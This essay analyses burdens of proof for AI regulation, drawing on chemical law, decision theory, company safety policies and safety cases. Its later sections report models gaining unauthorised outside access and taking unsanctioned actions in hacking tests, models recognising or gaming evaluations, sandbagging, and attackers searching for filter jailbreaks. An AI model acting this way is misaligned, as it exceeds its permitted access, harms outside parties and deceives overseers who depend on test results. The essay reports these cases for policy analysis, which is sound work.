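Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA could make a manufacturer test a chemical if it found that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. The agency therefore needed evidence of risk before it could order the tests that would provide such evidence. It had little evidence about chemicals that nobody had studied, and manufacturers that did no research did not provide any more.

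The Act also let the agency order tests without evidence that a chemical was harmful, if companies made it in large quantities and it reached many people or much of the environment. In either case, the agency had to issue a formal rule, which could take years to write and which companies could challenge in court.

The D.C. Circuit made it easier for the EPA to order chemical tests in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988). The industry argued that the agency could not order tests of an industrial chemical, 2-ethylhexanoic acid, until it had shown that an unreasonable risk was more probable than not. The court held that the EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting that people were exposed and that the chemical was toxic enough at that exposure to pose an unreasonable risk. The EPA could infer the exposure from how workers handled the chemical. An agency can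 therefore need much less evidence to demand information than to restrict a product, which is sensible because a wrongly ordered test does far less harm than a wrongful ban. The standard was still hard to meet for chemicals about which nobody knew enough to form a suspicion.

Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, the EPA can order tests when it needs the results to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It must still explain why it needs the results. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit threw out an order to test a solvent's effects on birds because the agency had not adequately justified the order.

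The change for new chemicals was larger. Under the 1976 Act, a manufacturer could start production after 90 days' notice if the EPA did nothing. Since 2016 the agency has had to decide on each new chemical. If it has too little information to judge the risk, it must restrict or forbid production until it gets more, so missing evidence now counts against the manufacturer. For chemicals already in use, the EPA must still find an unreasonable risk before it can restrict them. OpenAI's plan for mandatory evaluations, under which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, resembles the 1976 rule for new chemicals.

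### "No data, no market" and a duty to warn

The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, forbids companies to make or import a tonne or more of a chemical a year unless they have registered it, even if no regulator has asked for data. The article that sets this rule is headed "No data, no market". Companies must submit more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. The European Chemicals Agency checks that the file is complete but does not decide at that point whether the chemical is safe, so registration imposes a burden of production.

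Some especially dangerous substances also need authorisation. A company that wants to keep using one must show that it adequately controls the risks or, failing that, that the benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists. This is a burden of persuasion. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the European Commission's authorisation of lead-based pigments for paint, which Sweden had opposed, arguing that safer pigments were available. The court held that if doubts remain about whether alternatives exist, the applicant has failed to prove its case. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment two years later. For most other chemicals, the authorities must show an unacceptable risk before imposing a restriction.

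California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires the state to list chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. Businesses with at least ten employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to a listed chemical. No warning is needed if the exposure poses no significant risk, but a business that is sued has to prove this. For cancer, the threshold is no more than one extra case per 100,000 people over a lifetime. Private citizens can sue and keep a quarter of any penalty. The law therefore gives businesses a reason to find out how much of a chemical is safe.

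California's warning law can also produce odd results. Roasting coffee creates acrylamide, a chemical on the state's list. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge found that Starbucks and other sellers had failed to prove that the amount in coffee posed no significant risk, although nobody had shown that coffee causes cancer. The state exempted coffee the next year. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution barred California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientific bodies disagreed about whether it causes cancer and the state cannot make a company endorse one side. A law that made AI developers warn about disputed dangers, where the burden of proof matters most, could face the same objection.

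Legislators could adapt each of these rules to AI models:

| Chemical rule | A similar rule for AI | Result if the evidence on the deciding point is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | A regulator can order tests only after finding that a model may be dangerous | The model stays available |
| The same Act since 2016, for new chemicals | A regulator must review each new model, and restrict it if there is too little information to judge | Depends on whether the regulator counts the conflict as a lack of information |
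| REACH registration | No release without a complete file of test results, with more tests for more widely used models | The release goes ahead if the file is complete |
| REACH authorisation | Models with listed abilities need permission | The developer does not get permission |
| Proposition 65 | A developer must warn users of a listed danger unless it proves the risk insignificant | The developer must warn, but can release |

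The adaptation would be inexact. A chemical's tonnage is a fair guide to how many people will encounter it, but a single attacker with one copy of a model could do great damage.

### When precaution is itself dangerous

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong principle, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He accepts the weak version, since governments are rarely certain about anything. But he argues that the strong version is incoherent, because every option carries risks. Blocking a new technology can also lead to deaths, so a rule against any activity that threatens harm would forbid blocking it too. Peterson (2006) likewise writes that "doing nothing is a decision in itself." Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give people an answer only because they notice vivid or novel dangers and overlook familiar ones.

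What happened after lead was removed from petrol seems to support Sunstein. In the 1980s and 1990s, many refiners that had to remove lead replaced it with an additive called MTBE, which was cheap and reduced smog. But it leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the United States, as McGarity (2019) recounts in *MTBE*. Congress had foreseen this kind of problem, because the law in *Ethyl* required the EPA to consider the likely substitute before banning an additive outright. Few people would conclude from the MTBE crisis that lead should have stayed in petrol, and McGarity does not blame precaution for it. He calls it "a precautionary tale" in his subtitle and identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented it or made it much smaller.

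An invented example shows how a one-sided rule can do harm. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and delaying it carries a 4% chance that defenders miss a flaw and a different attack kills 500. The expected toll is 10 deaths from release and 20 from delay. A regulator that considered only the risk of release would delay the model, which would lead to ten more deaths on average. In practice, nobody would know these probabilities.

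Philosophers have tried to defend the strong precautionary principle against Sunstein's objection. Daniel Steel argues that a precaution must pass the same test as the activity it restricts. A regulator who takes the risk of an attack seriously because of a plausible hypothesis must also take seriously a plausible hypothesis that delay would cause harm. This makes the principle consistent, but when both hypotheses are plausible, the regulator still has to compare them, as Sunstein would.

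Stephen Gardiner would apply strict precaution only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, people care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and the alternatives include outcomes that nobody could accept. Under those conditions, it makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein himself accepts something similar for potential catastrophes. The first and third conditions plausibly hold for some frontier models. People will disagree about the second, because someone who expects AI to cure diseases cares a great deal about the gains.

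Others argue for delay because a regulator can end a delay but cannot undo a catastrophe. That is a good reason to wait when more evidence is likely to arrive soon, but a poor reason to wait indefinitely. People harmed by the delay may not recover either.

Sunstein's objection applies most strongly to a rule that lets the proponent address only the risk of going ahead, as the limits that Wasil and colleagues propose for AI would. It is much weaker against *Telstra*. Under that rule, a developer that failed to disprove the danger could still argue that delay would be worse, and the decision-maker would have to consider its evidence.

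## What evidence should be enough to move the burden

The two conditions in *Telstra*, a serious threat and considerable scientific uncertainty about it, do not specify how probable the damage must be before the burden moves. We can use decision theory to work out that probability from how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The cost of each mistake

A regulator deciding on a release can make two mistakes. It can block a safe model, at a cost to society of C_b, or allow a dangerous one, at a cost of C_a. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Blocking is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_b. Allowing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × C_a. Blocking is cheaper on average when

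p × C_a > (1 − p) × C_b

or, after rearranging,

p > C_b / (C_b + C_a).

If allowing a dangerous model and blocking a safe one are equally harmful, the threshold for blocking is a 50% probability of danger, which matches the civil courts' "more likely than not" standard. Judges and scholars usually defend that standard by assuming that both mistakes are equally harmful. Kaplow (2012) calls this assumption ad hoc in *Burden of Proof*. If allowing a dangerous model is nine times as harmful as blocking a safe one, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1%. Someone who thinks that blocking a safe model is three times as harmful as allowing a dangerous one should block only if the probability of danger exceeds 75%.

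A dangerous model can also be useful, so C_a is the harm the model does minus the benefits people would lose without it. Kaplow makes the same subtraction.

### What one test result shows

Suppose that 2% of new frontier models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
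|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 16 | 49 | 16 of 65, about 25% |
| Test clears the model | 4 | 931 | 4 of 935, about 0.4% |
| All models, before testing | 20 | 980 | 2% |

A positive test result raises the probability that a model is dangerous about twelvefold, yet three out of four flagged models are safe. A regulator that had to prove a flagged model was more likely than not dangerous would therefore lose, but it would block the same model if the threshold were a 1% probability of danger.

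The relative harm of the two errors also determines who should have to produce the test result. If allowing a dangerous model is between about 3 and 49 times as harmful as blocking a safe one, the regulator should allow an untested model but block one that the test flags, so objectors need a positive result. If the ratio is between 49 and about 233, the regulator should block an untested model but allow one that the test clears, so the developer needs a negative result. If the ratio is below 3 or above 233, this test should not change the decision. People who disagree about who should produce the result may therefore be disagreeing about the ratio.

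### Why a 25% chance can justify demanding an answer

A regulator can also demand a safety case before deciding whether to block a system, which costs much less than a block. Suppose a safety case costs $20 million, while blocking a safe system or allowing an unsafe one costs $500 million. Because the two mistakes cost the same, "more likely than not" is the right test for blocking.

Releasing a flagged model without further review carries an expected loss of about $123 million, roughly a quarter of $500 million. A $20 million safety case that reliably separated dangerous models from safe ones would avoid that loss. Even one that exposed only half of the dangerous models, and never condemned a safe one, would avoid about $62 million. Releasing a model that the test has cleared carries an expected loss of only about $2 million, so the regulator should require nothing more from its developer.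 For an untested model, the expected loss is $10 million, which is enough to justify a cheap test but not a full safety case.

A positive result can therefore shift the burden of production to the developer even when it is too weak to justify blocking the release. The burden of persuasion matters if the developer's answer is inconclusive and the chance of danger stays at 25%. The release should then go ahead if releasing a dangerous system would be as bad as blocking a safe one, but not if it would be 99 times as bad.

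Legislators could reach the second result and keep the familiar civil standard by changing what someone has to prove. The lead opinion in the *Benzene* case required OSHA to show that a "significant risk" more likely than not existed. The positive test result is good evidence of a significant risk that a model is dangerous, even though it does not show that the model is more likely than not dangerous.

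### Numbers that nobody has

The example depends on the share of models that are dangerous, which nobody knows. The same positive result would mean a 3% chance of danger if only 0.2% of models were dangerous, and an 80% chance if 20% were.

Some lawyers object to using such base rates in court. Kaplow replies that ignoring them would be harmful when a decision concerns future conduct, just as a doctor could not interpret a test without knowing how common the disease is. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, would treat "more likely than not" as a comparison between two probabilities instead of a 50% threshold. In the example, a dangerous model is 16 times as likely as a safe one to fail the test, but safe models are 49 times as common, so a model that fails is still about three times as likely to be safe as dangerous. A court that compared only the failure rates would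 conclude that the model is dangerous.

The test's accuracy is also uncertain. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If the test in the example caught only 40% of dangerous models, a positive result would still mean a 14% chance of danger. But a negative result would leave a chance of about 1.3%, which is no longer low enough to meet the 1% threshold.

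Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider current risk estimates too unreliable to determine a release decision, and warn that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low ones. They would use a limit on risk to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. The error-cost rule is likewise more useful for checking whether a proposed trigger makes sense than as a formula for officials to apply to each model.

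### When a fixed probability is the wrong standard

Kaplow compares licensing to medicine. A sensible doctor deciding whether to operate considers how dangerous the disease and the operation are, not just whether the disease is more than 50% likely. An examiner should likewise want stronger evidence of safe driving from someone who will carry hazardous substances than from an ordinary motorist. A statute that set one probability threshold for every AI model would ignore such differences in possible harm. A model that might help start an epidemic needs a different threshold from one that might help with petty fraud.

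Kaplow argues that the calculation changes much more after harm has occurred. A judgment against the developer cannot undo the attack on the pumping station, so its main value is in how the prospect of such judgments affects other developers. Courts should accept weaker evidence if the conduct is very harmful and easy to deter, and if few careful companies would give up useful work for fear of mistaken judgments. They should require stronger evidence if the opposite is true. The probability that this developer was careless does not directly measure any of these effects.

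A stricter standard can even increase the number of mistaken judgments. If it weakens deterrence, more accidents happen, more investigations follow, and more innocent parties come under suspicion. Kaplow presents this as a possibility and accepts that the data needed to set the best standard are not readily available. A developer that was probably careful could also reasonably object that it is unfair for a court to make it pay in order to influence other companies.

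Governments can abuse a low threshold. Kaplow notes that a demanding standard protects political opponents from officials who can concentrate their resources on one target, and that the same concern can arise in civil cases. In the example, an official who may block any model with a 1% chance of being dangerous could block almost any frontier model, since the starting rate is 2%. This is a strong reason to have an outside body review the official's decision quickly, but a weaker reason to raise the threshold for every model, because a higher threshold would also protect the dangerous ones.

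### Who can produce the evidence more cheaply

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, offer a rule for deciding who should have to bring evidence, whatever the standard of proof. By "burden of proof" they mean the burden of production. In their model, the party with the burden presents evidence only if it is favourable, and the other party presents nothing. If the plaintiff alleges that something happened, the expected cost of putting the burden on the plaintiff is therefore the probability that it did happen multiplied by the plaintiff's cost of showing it. Courts should put the burden on the plaintiff when

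probability that it happened × plaintiff's cost < probability that it did not × defendant's cost.

This explains why plaintiffs usually have the burden. Most people obey the law most of the time, so requiring proof of the rare violation costs less than requiring proof of compliance in every case. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, people comply 90% of the time and proof costs the plaintiff 50% more than the defendant. The plaintiff should still have the burden unless the initial evidence is at least six times as likely after a violation as after lawful conduct.

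A positive test can change the water utilities' position much more sharply. With a 2% chance of danger, they should produce the evidence unless it would cost them more than 49 times what it would cost the developer. After a positive test, the burden should move to the developer if the utilities' costs are more than about three times as high. A developer with the model, the records and a testing team could easily have costs that much lower. These costs include legal disclosure, such as searching thousands of files for the relevant ones.

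Hay and Spier's model assumes that both sides know what the evidence shows, that the court sees all of it or none, and that it is cheap to present relative to what is at stake. Under these assumptions, the court always decides correctly, and the burden affects only the cost of reaching the decision. None of them fits frontier AI well. The utilities don't know what is in the developer's files, and the developer may not know what its AI model can do. The rule is still a good reason to make developers run and disclose tests, but it cannot determine who should lose when the tests are inconclusive.

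Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, argues that a party whose behavior is in dispute has the strongest incentive to behave well when the other party bears the burden of proof. In a lawsuit over a developer's carelessness, that would leave the burden with the victim. The argument applies less clearly to a hearing about what a model can do, because the question there is not only how carefully the developer behaved.

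### Compute, capabilities, incidents and silence

Four kinds of fact could move a burden to an AI developer: heavy use of computing power in training, a worrying test result, an incident, and a failure to test or disclose. They differ in how early they become available and how much they reveal about danger.

Training compute is the earliest evidence available, because a developer can forecast it before building a model. But Koessler and colleagues call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter. In the example, a regulator who knows that a model is large may know only that it belongs to a group in which 2% are dangerous. That can justify requiring tests and a report, but it is a weak basis for a ban. The compute presumption in Article 51 of the EU's AI Act leads only to extra duties.

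Capability results are more informative, and Koessler and colleagues would make them a key trigger for further safety measures. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in the policies of nine of twelve AI companies. A threshold has to specify what the model's help is compared with. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers meaningful help to novices beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a baseline that excludes generative AI.

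If the baseline moved to include every model already on sale, each new model might add too little help to reach the threshold, even if ten such models in succession added a great deal. A fixed baseline prevents this. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, that rival models could find the same software flaws, depended on a moving baseline. Such a comparison is a fair way to judge whether withdrawing one model would reduce the danger, but a poor way to decide whether the danger has become too great.

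An incident is strong evidence only if it would seldom happen without the suspected cause. Hay and Spier contrast a surgical instrument left inside a patient, which strongly suggests carelessness, with an operation that fails, which may not. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and enters another company's computers similarly suggests that the developer's controls were inadequate. An ordinary hacking attack by someone who also used a chatbot is weaker evidence that the chatbot was the cause, because such attacks were common before chatbots. The first incident could also be a catastrophe, so a rule should count escapes and near misses that hurt nobody.

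A party's failure to produce evidence can also be strong evidence against it. In Hay and Spier's example, both parties have an authentic video of the disputed event and expect the defendant to lose if neither shows it. If the defendant does not produce the video, the court can infer that it is unfavourable to the defendant, even under a very strict standard of proof. The same inference works against a developer that has run a full test on a simulated water network and refuses to disclose the result.

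A regulator cannot infer that a developer is hiding a bad result if the developer never ran the test. The developer may have lacked the money or not thought of the danger, so the regulator should usually order the test. Moving the burden of persuasion is easier to justify if the developer refuses to run it, or if the evidence no longer exists because the developer failed to keep records that the law required.

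### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

Researchers rule a capability in by showing that a model has it, and rule it out by showing that the model lacks it. For many models, they have done neither. These models get safeguards if a policy requires them until someone has ruled the capability out, but not if it requires them only after someone has ruled the capability in.

Anthropic's policy already took the stricter form when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Since October 2024, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had required an affirmative case, instead of a fixed list of tests, that a model was "sufficiently far away" from each danger threshold to keep the ordinary safeguards. The company released Claude Sonnet 4 on that basis.

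Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Automatic filters screened requests and answers for dangerous help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, to make it hard for a thief to copy a very large model unnoticed.

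The error-cost rule supports that choice. Wrongly omitting the safeguards might have helped someone build a weapon. Adding them unnecessarily would have done less harm, because Anthropic expected the filters to need only moderate extra computing power and sometimes to block harmless requests, and it could remove the safeguards if further tests ruled out the danger. The same doubt would be a weaker reason to withhold the model from everyone.

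OpenAI took a similar precautionary approach in July 2025 to ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, though its policy was worded differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the policy as requiring safeguards for systems that "cross" the High threshold. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 review that multiple developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

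In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Its assessments had also become more subjective than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, although its policy did not yet require a full case on that danger. Anthropic had thus taken on the burden of production earlier, while there was still doubt about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

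Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its systems will not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, and that third parties ideally judge whether the argument is good enough. But Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally. It commits to delay in a few situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

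Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but it is a better argument for a law that binds all developers than for leaving the burden to each company. Anthropic's policy does keep the safeguards introduced for Opus 4 or better ones. It also suggests that for models that might sabotage important work, developers need more evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. When the risk is only plausible, a fairly simple argument from the model's limited abilities may be enough.

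The threshold itself can also change. Anthropic clarified its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and revised it in July. Under the July version, the company would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Publishing the changes lets outsiders criticise them, but a company that sets its own threshold can change it just as its models get close. The alignment check that OpenAI had introduced for its Astra model by September 2026 was also the company's own.

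### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The choice of trigger is part of a wider dispute about how much evidence AI policy needs. In the 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

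Some writers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, distrust restrictions based on speculation and want strong evidence first. A mistaken rule does harm immediately and may be hard to repeal once companies and agencies have organised themselves around it.

Critics of that approach reply that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers, because rare catastrophes produce little data and developers control much of the information about their own models. A government that waits for proof may never get it, as experience under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 showed.

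The disagreement narrows when each measure has its own threshold, so that a duty to report test results requires little evidence and a long ban requires much more. People who distrust early restrictions can therefore support rules that generate evidence, as the Carnegie Endowment does in its defence of SB 53.

Some disagreement remains over dangers that might cause irreversible harm before good evidence arrives. Under the error-cost rule, a low probability is enough to justify acting in those cases, but someone who starts from a 0.1% chance and someone who starts from a 10% chance can both apply the rule correctly and still disagree, and no current test settles which is right.

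### Thresholds for four disputes

The percentages in the table below are judgements that no court or legislature has adopted. They are based on the assumption that allowing a dangerous model does between 9 and 99 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, which gives a threshold of 1% to 10% before release. A recall disrupts customers who already depend on the model. If that makes a wrongful recall ten times as harmful as a wrongful delay, and the harm from a dangerous model is unchanged, a threshold of 1% rises to about 9%.

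In the water utilities' case, these thresholds would require the developer to respond to the evidence from the simulated break-in. Its study of amateurs would meet this burden of production. But evenly balanced evidence means a 50% chance of danger, far above the 10% threshold, so the release would stop unless the developer added safeguards or limited access enough to reduce that chance. If the regulator ignored the break-in, the utilities could force it to investigate, but forcing it to block the release would be much harder.

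| Dispute | Enough to demand an answer | Enough to decide the dispute | Main judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer against regulator, before release | High training compute, for tests and a report; a positive capability result, for a safety case | The developer persuades the regulator that the chance of severe danger, with safeguards, is below 1% to 10% | A dangerous release costs far more than a delay |
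| Regulator against developer, for a recall | A serious incident, or a new way round the safeguards | A chance of severe danger of about 10%, for a short emergency order; for a lasting one, the regulator persuades a court that a significant risk is more likely than not | Speed matters in an emergency, but a lasting order needs protection against abuse |
| Affected party against developer, after harm | Plausible evidence that the model contributed | The affected party proves its case as more likely than not; the developer must disprove it if it skipped required tests or failed to keep or disclose required records | Mistakes about compensation cost the two sides roughly the same, unless the developer caused the gap in the evidence |
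| Affected party against a regulator that will not act | A specific danger with more than theoretical support | The regulator orders tests or publishes its reasons by a deadline; to force a block, the affected party persuades a court that no reasonable regulator could refuse | An unnecessary investigation is cheap, but a court is badly placed to make the release decision itself |

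## Whether a developer can prove an AI system safe

A rule that requires developers to persuade a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it works only if they can do so, and some critics doubt they can. These critics argue that nobody knows what a proof of safety for a frontier model would look like, so requiring one amounts to a ban. They expect that a regulator trying to avoid a ban would accept a poor substitute, such as thousands of pages that only a company with a compliance department could write, or proof of some narrow point with little bearing on catastrophe.

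The usual reply is that the developer only has to show that the risk is below a stated level for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as showing that the probability of a catastrophe, in a particular setting and over a particular period, is below an acceptable limit, for example 0.1%. The developer needs a new assessment to extend the period.

That answers the objection taken literally, but if no available evidence can show that a system meets the limit, the limit still works as a ban. The dispute therefore depends on how good the evidence can be.

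### From claim to evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot take over a water utility's pump controls". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a record of the model failing in 50 simulated utilities. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for example that the simulated utilities were no harder to break into than real ones. If they were harder, the claim could be false even if the test record was accurate.

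Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer would build a full case that its AI system is safe. The developer first defines the whole system, including the models, the other software and the staff who review flagged outputs, and the setting in which the system will operate. It then turns "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. It also justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that thieves cannot copy the weights. Next, it divides the system into smaller parts and argues that each is unlikely to cause one of those outcomes alone. Finally, it argues that the parts are unlikely to cause one together, which matters when a company runs millions of copies of a model.

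A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is incapable of the harm in question (inability), because safeguards would stop it (control), because it would not cause the harm even if it could (trustworthiness), or because a credible AI adviser has judged it safe (deference). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in that order as models become more capable. Deference still requires someone to show first that the adviser is trustworthy.

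A developer writing its own safety case may leave out dangers it has not considered, and the regulator may not notice. The official inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues would have regulators review both kinds of case, with outside experts paid to argue that the system is dangerous. The developer would still bear the burden of persuasion.

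Even so, a safety case for AI has weaker foundations than one for an aircraft. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it, as Lee and colleagues point out. If a company builds a product on another firm's model, the supplier can also update the model after the company has finished its safety case.

### An argument that the model cannot do the harm

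Suppose a developer claims that a model, weaker than the one in the invented dispute, could not help anyone take over a utility's pump controls. An inability argument has to hold even without safeguards, so the developer must assume that attackers can use the model however they like. Following Clymer and colleagues, it would have to establish five points:

| What the developer must show | How it could be wrong |
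|---|---|
| A model that fails a set of safe substitute tasks, such as finding flaws in mock control software, could not carry out the real attack | The real attack may not need those skills, for example if the model can trick an engineer into revealing a password |
| The model fails the tasks even after extra training on experts' demonstrations | The testers may have stopped training too early |
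| The extra training would have revealed the ability if the model had it | The model may succeed by a method that the experts did not demonstrate, or a very advanced model may resist the training |
| The model will stay incapable for as long as people use it | Users may connect it to better tools, or retrain it if they have the weights |
| The testers are about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to use the model | Attackers may be more numerous, more patient or more inventive |

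Testers use the extra training to reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss, including any hidden by sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. But Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not have a good understanding of when this training works.

Small doubts about each point add up. If a regulator is 90% confident in each of the five points, and they are independent, it should be only 59% confident that all of them hold. The argument alone therefore cannot support a very low estimate of risk, although the chance that the model is dangerous is not necessarily 41%, since a harmless model can have a flawed safety case.

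A developer can leave a margin of safety by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the test tasks. If the model can't find a security flaw even when told which file to read, better tools are unlikely to make it a capable attacker. Clymer and colleagues consider it unlikely that GPT-2, an early language model, would cause a catastrophe, so the critics are wrong if they mean that no model could pass.

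The margin disappears as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but unlikely to work for very capable systems, because an AI that could automate half of all mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities. In the invented dispute, the developer can no longer claim that its model is incapable of breaking into a utility network, since the model has broken into a simulated one. The developer would have to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

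A safety case that relies on safeguards fails if the safeguards are not working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the automatic filters it relied on against chemical and biological misuse, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A safety case written during those months could have described the filters' design correctly and still been wrong about the protection they gave.

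### What a clean test record proves

Developers can test safeguards many times and count the failures. Suppose a filter has an unknown failure rate p, and a tester runs n independent trials without seeing a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

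If an AI system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To show a rate below one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. Even if a regulator accepted 50% confidence, the developer would need about 700,000 trials without a failure.

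Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would have about 100 failures a day at that rate, though perhaps few would do serious harm. A developer also cannot use this method to rule out catastrophes, because showing that a release carries less than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would take about 3,000 comparable releases without one.

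The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth incident, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

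All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, in which a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Tests that share a fault are not independent, so a thousand tests in one badly configured environment might provide little more information than a single test.

A failure rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and the model's safeguards switched off. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). The two rates are not directly comparable because the models and the definitions of an incident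 differed, but a regulator who saw only the lower rate could badly misjudge the risk in AISI's setting.

The independence assumption fails when users are attackers. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past a filter. An ordinary user will almost never find one by accident, but an attacker can have software try ten million phrasings, keep one that works and use it for every later request. The attacker's success rate is then close to 100%, even though the developer's one-in-a-million figure was correct for ordinary requests. Attackers can also share what they find, and Clymer and colleagues warn that users may collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did.

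Against attackers, it is more informative to measure how much time, skill and money expert testers need to get past the filter. A regulator can compare that with what likely attackers have. But this comparison is a judgement about people, and no number of trials in which the filter holds can turn it into a statistical bound.

### Abilities that tests miss

Tests can reveal a dangerous ability more easily than they can rule one out. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this difference mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale and estimate how dangerous a system is by the highest level that any test detects. They assume tests never detect an ability the system lacks, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

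In their model, the chance that tests place a system at or below level y, when its true level is t, is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y to t,

where r(u) measures how sensitive the tests are at level u. Suppose the true level is 8, the regulator acts on anything above 5, and the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level. The tests will miss the danger 22% of the time. If nobody has built tests for levels above 6, they will miss it 61% of the time. Real tests can err in the other direction too, for instance when a model answers exam questions about weapons but could not help anyone build one.

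Sufficiently hard tests are already scarce. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to automating AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal activity during simulated situations and scoring whether awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The tools for reading internal activity are imperfect, which limits the reliability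 of these scores. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic barely estimated how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a regulator can't tell how far to discount good results.

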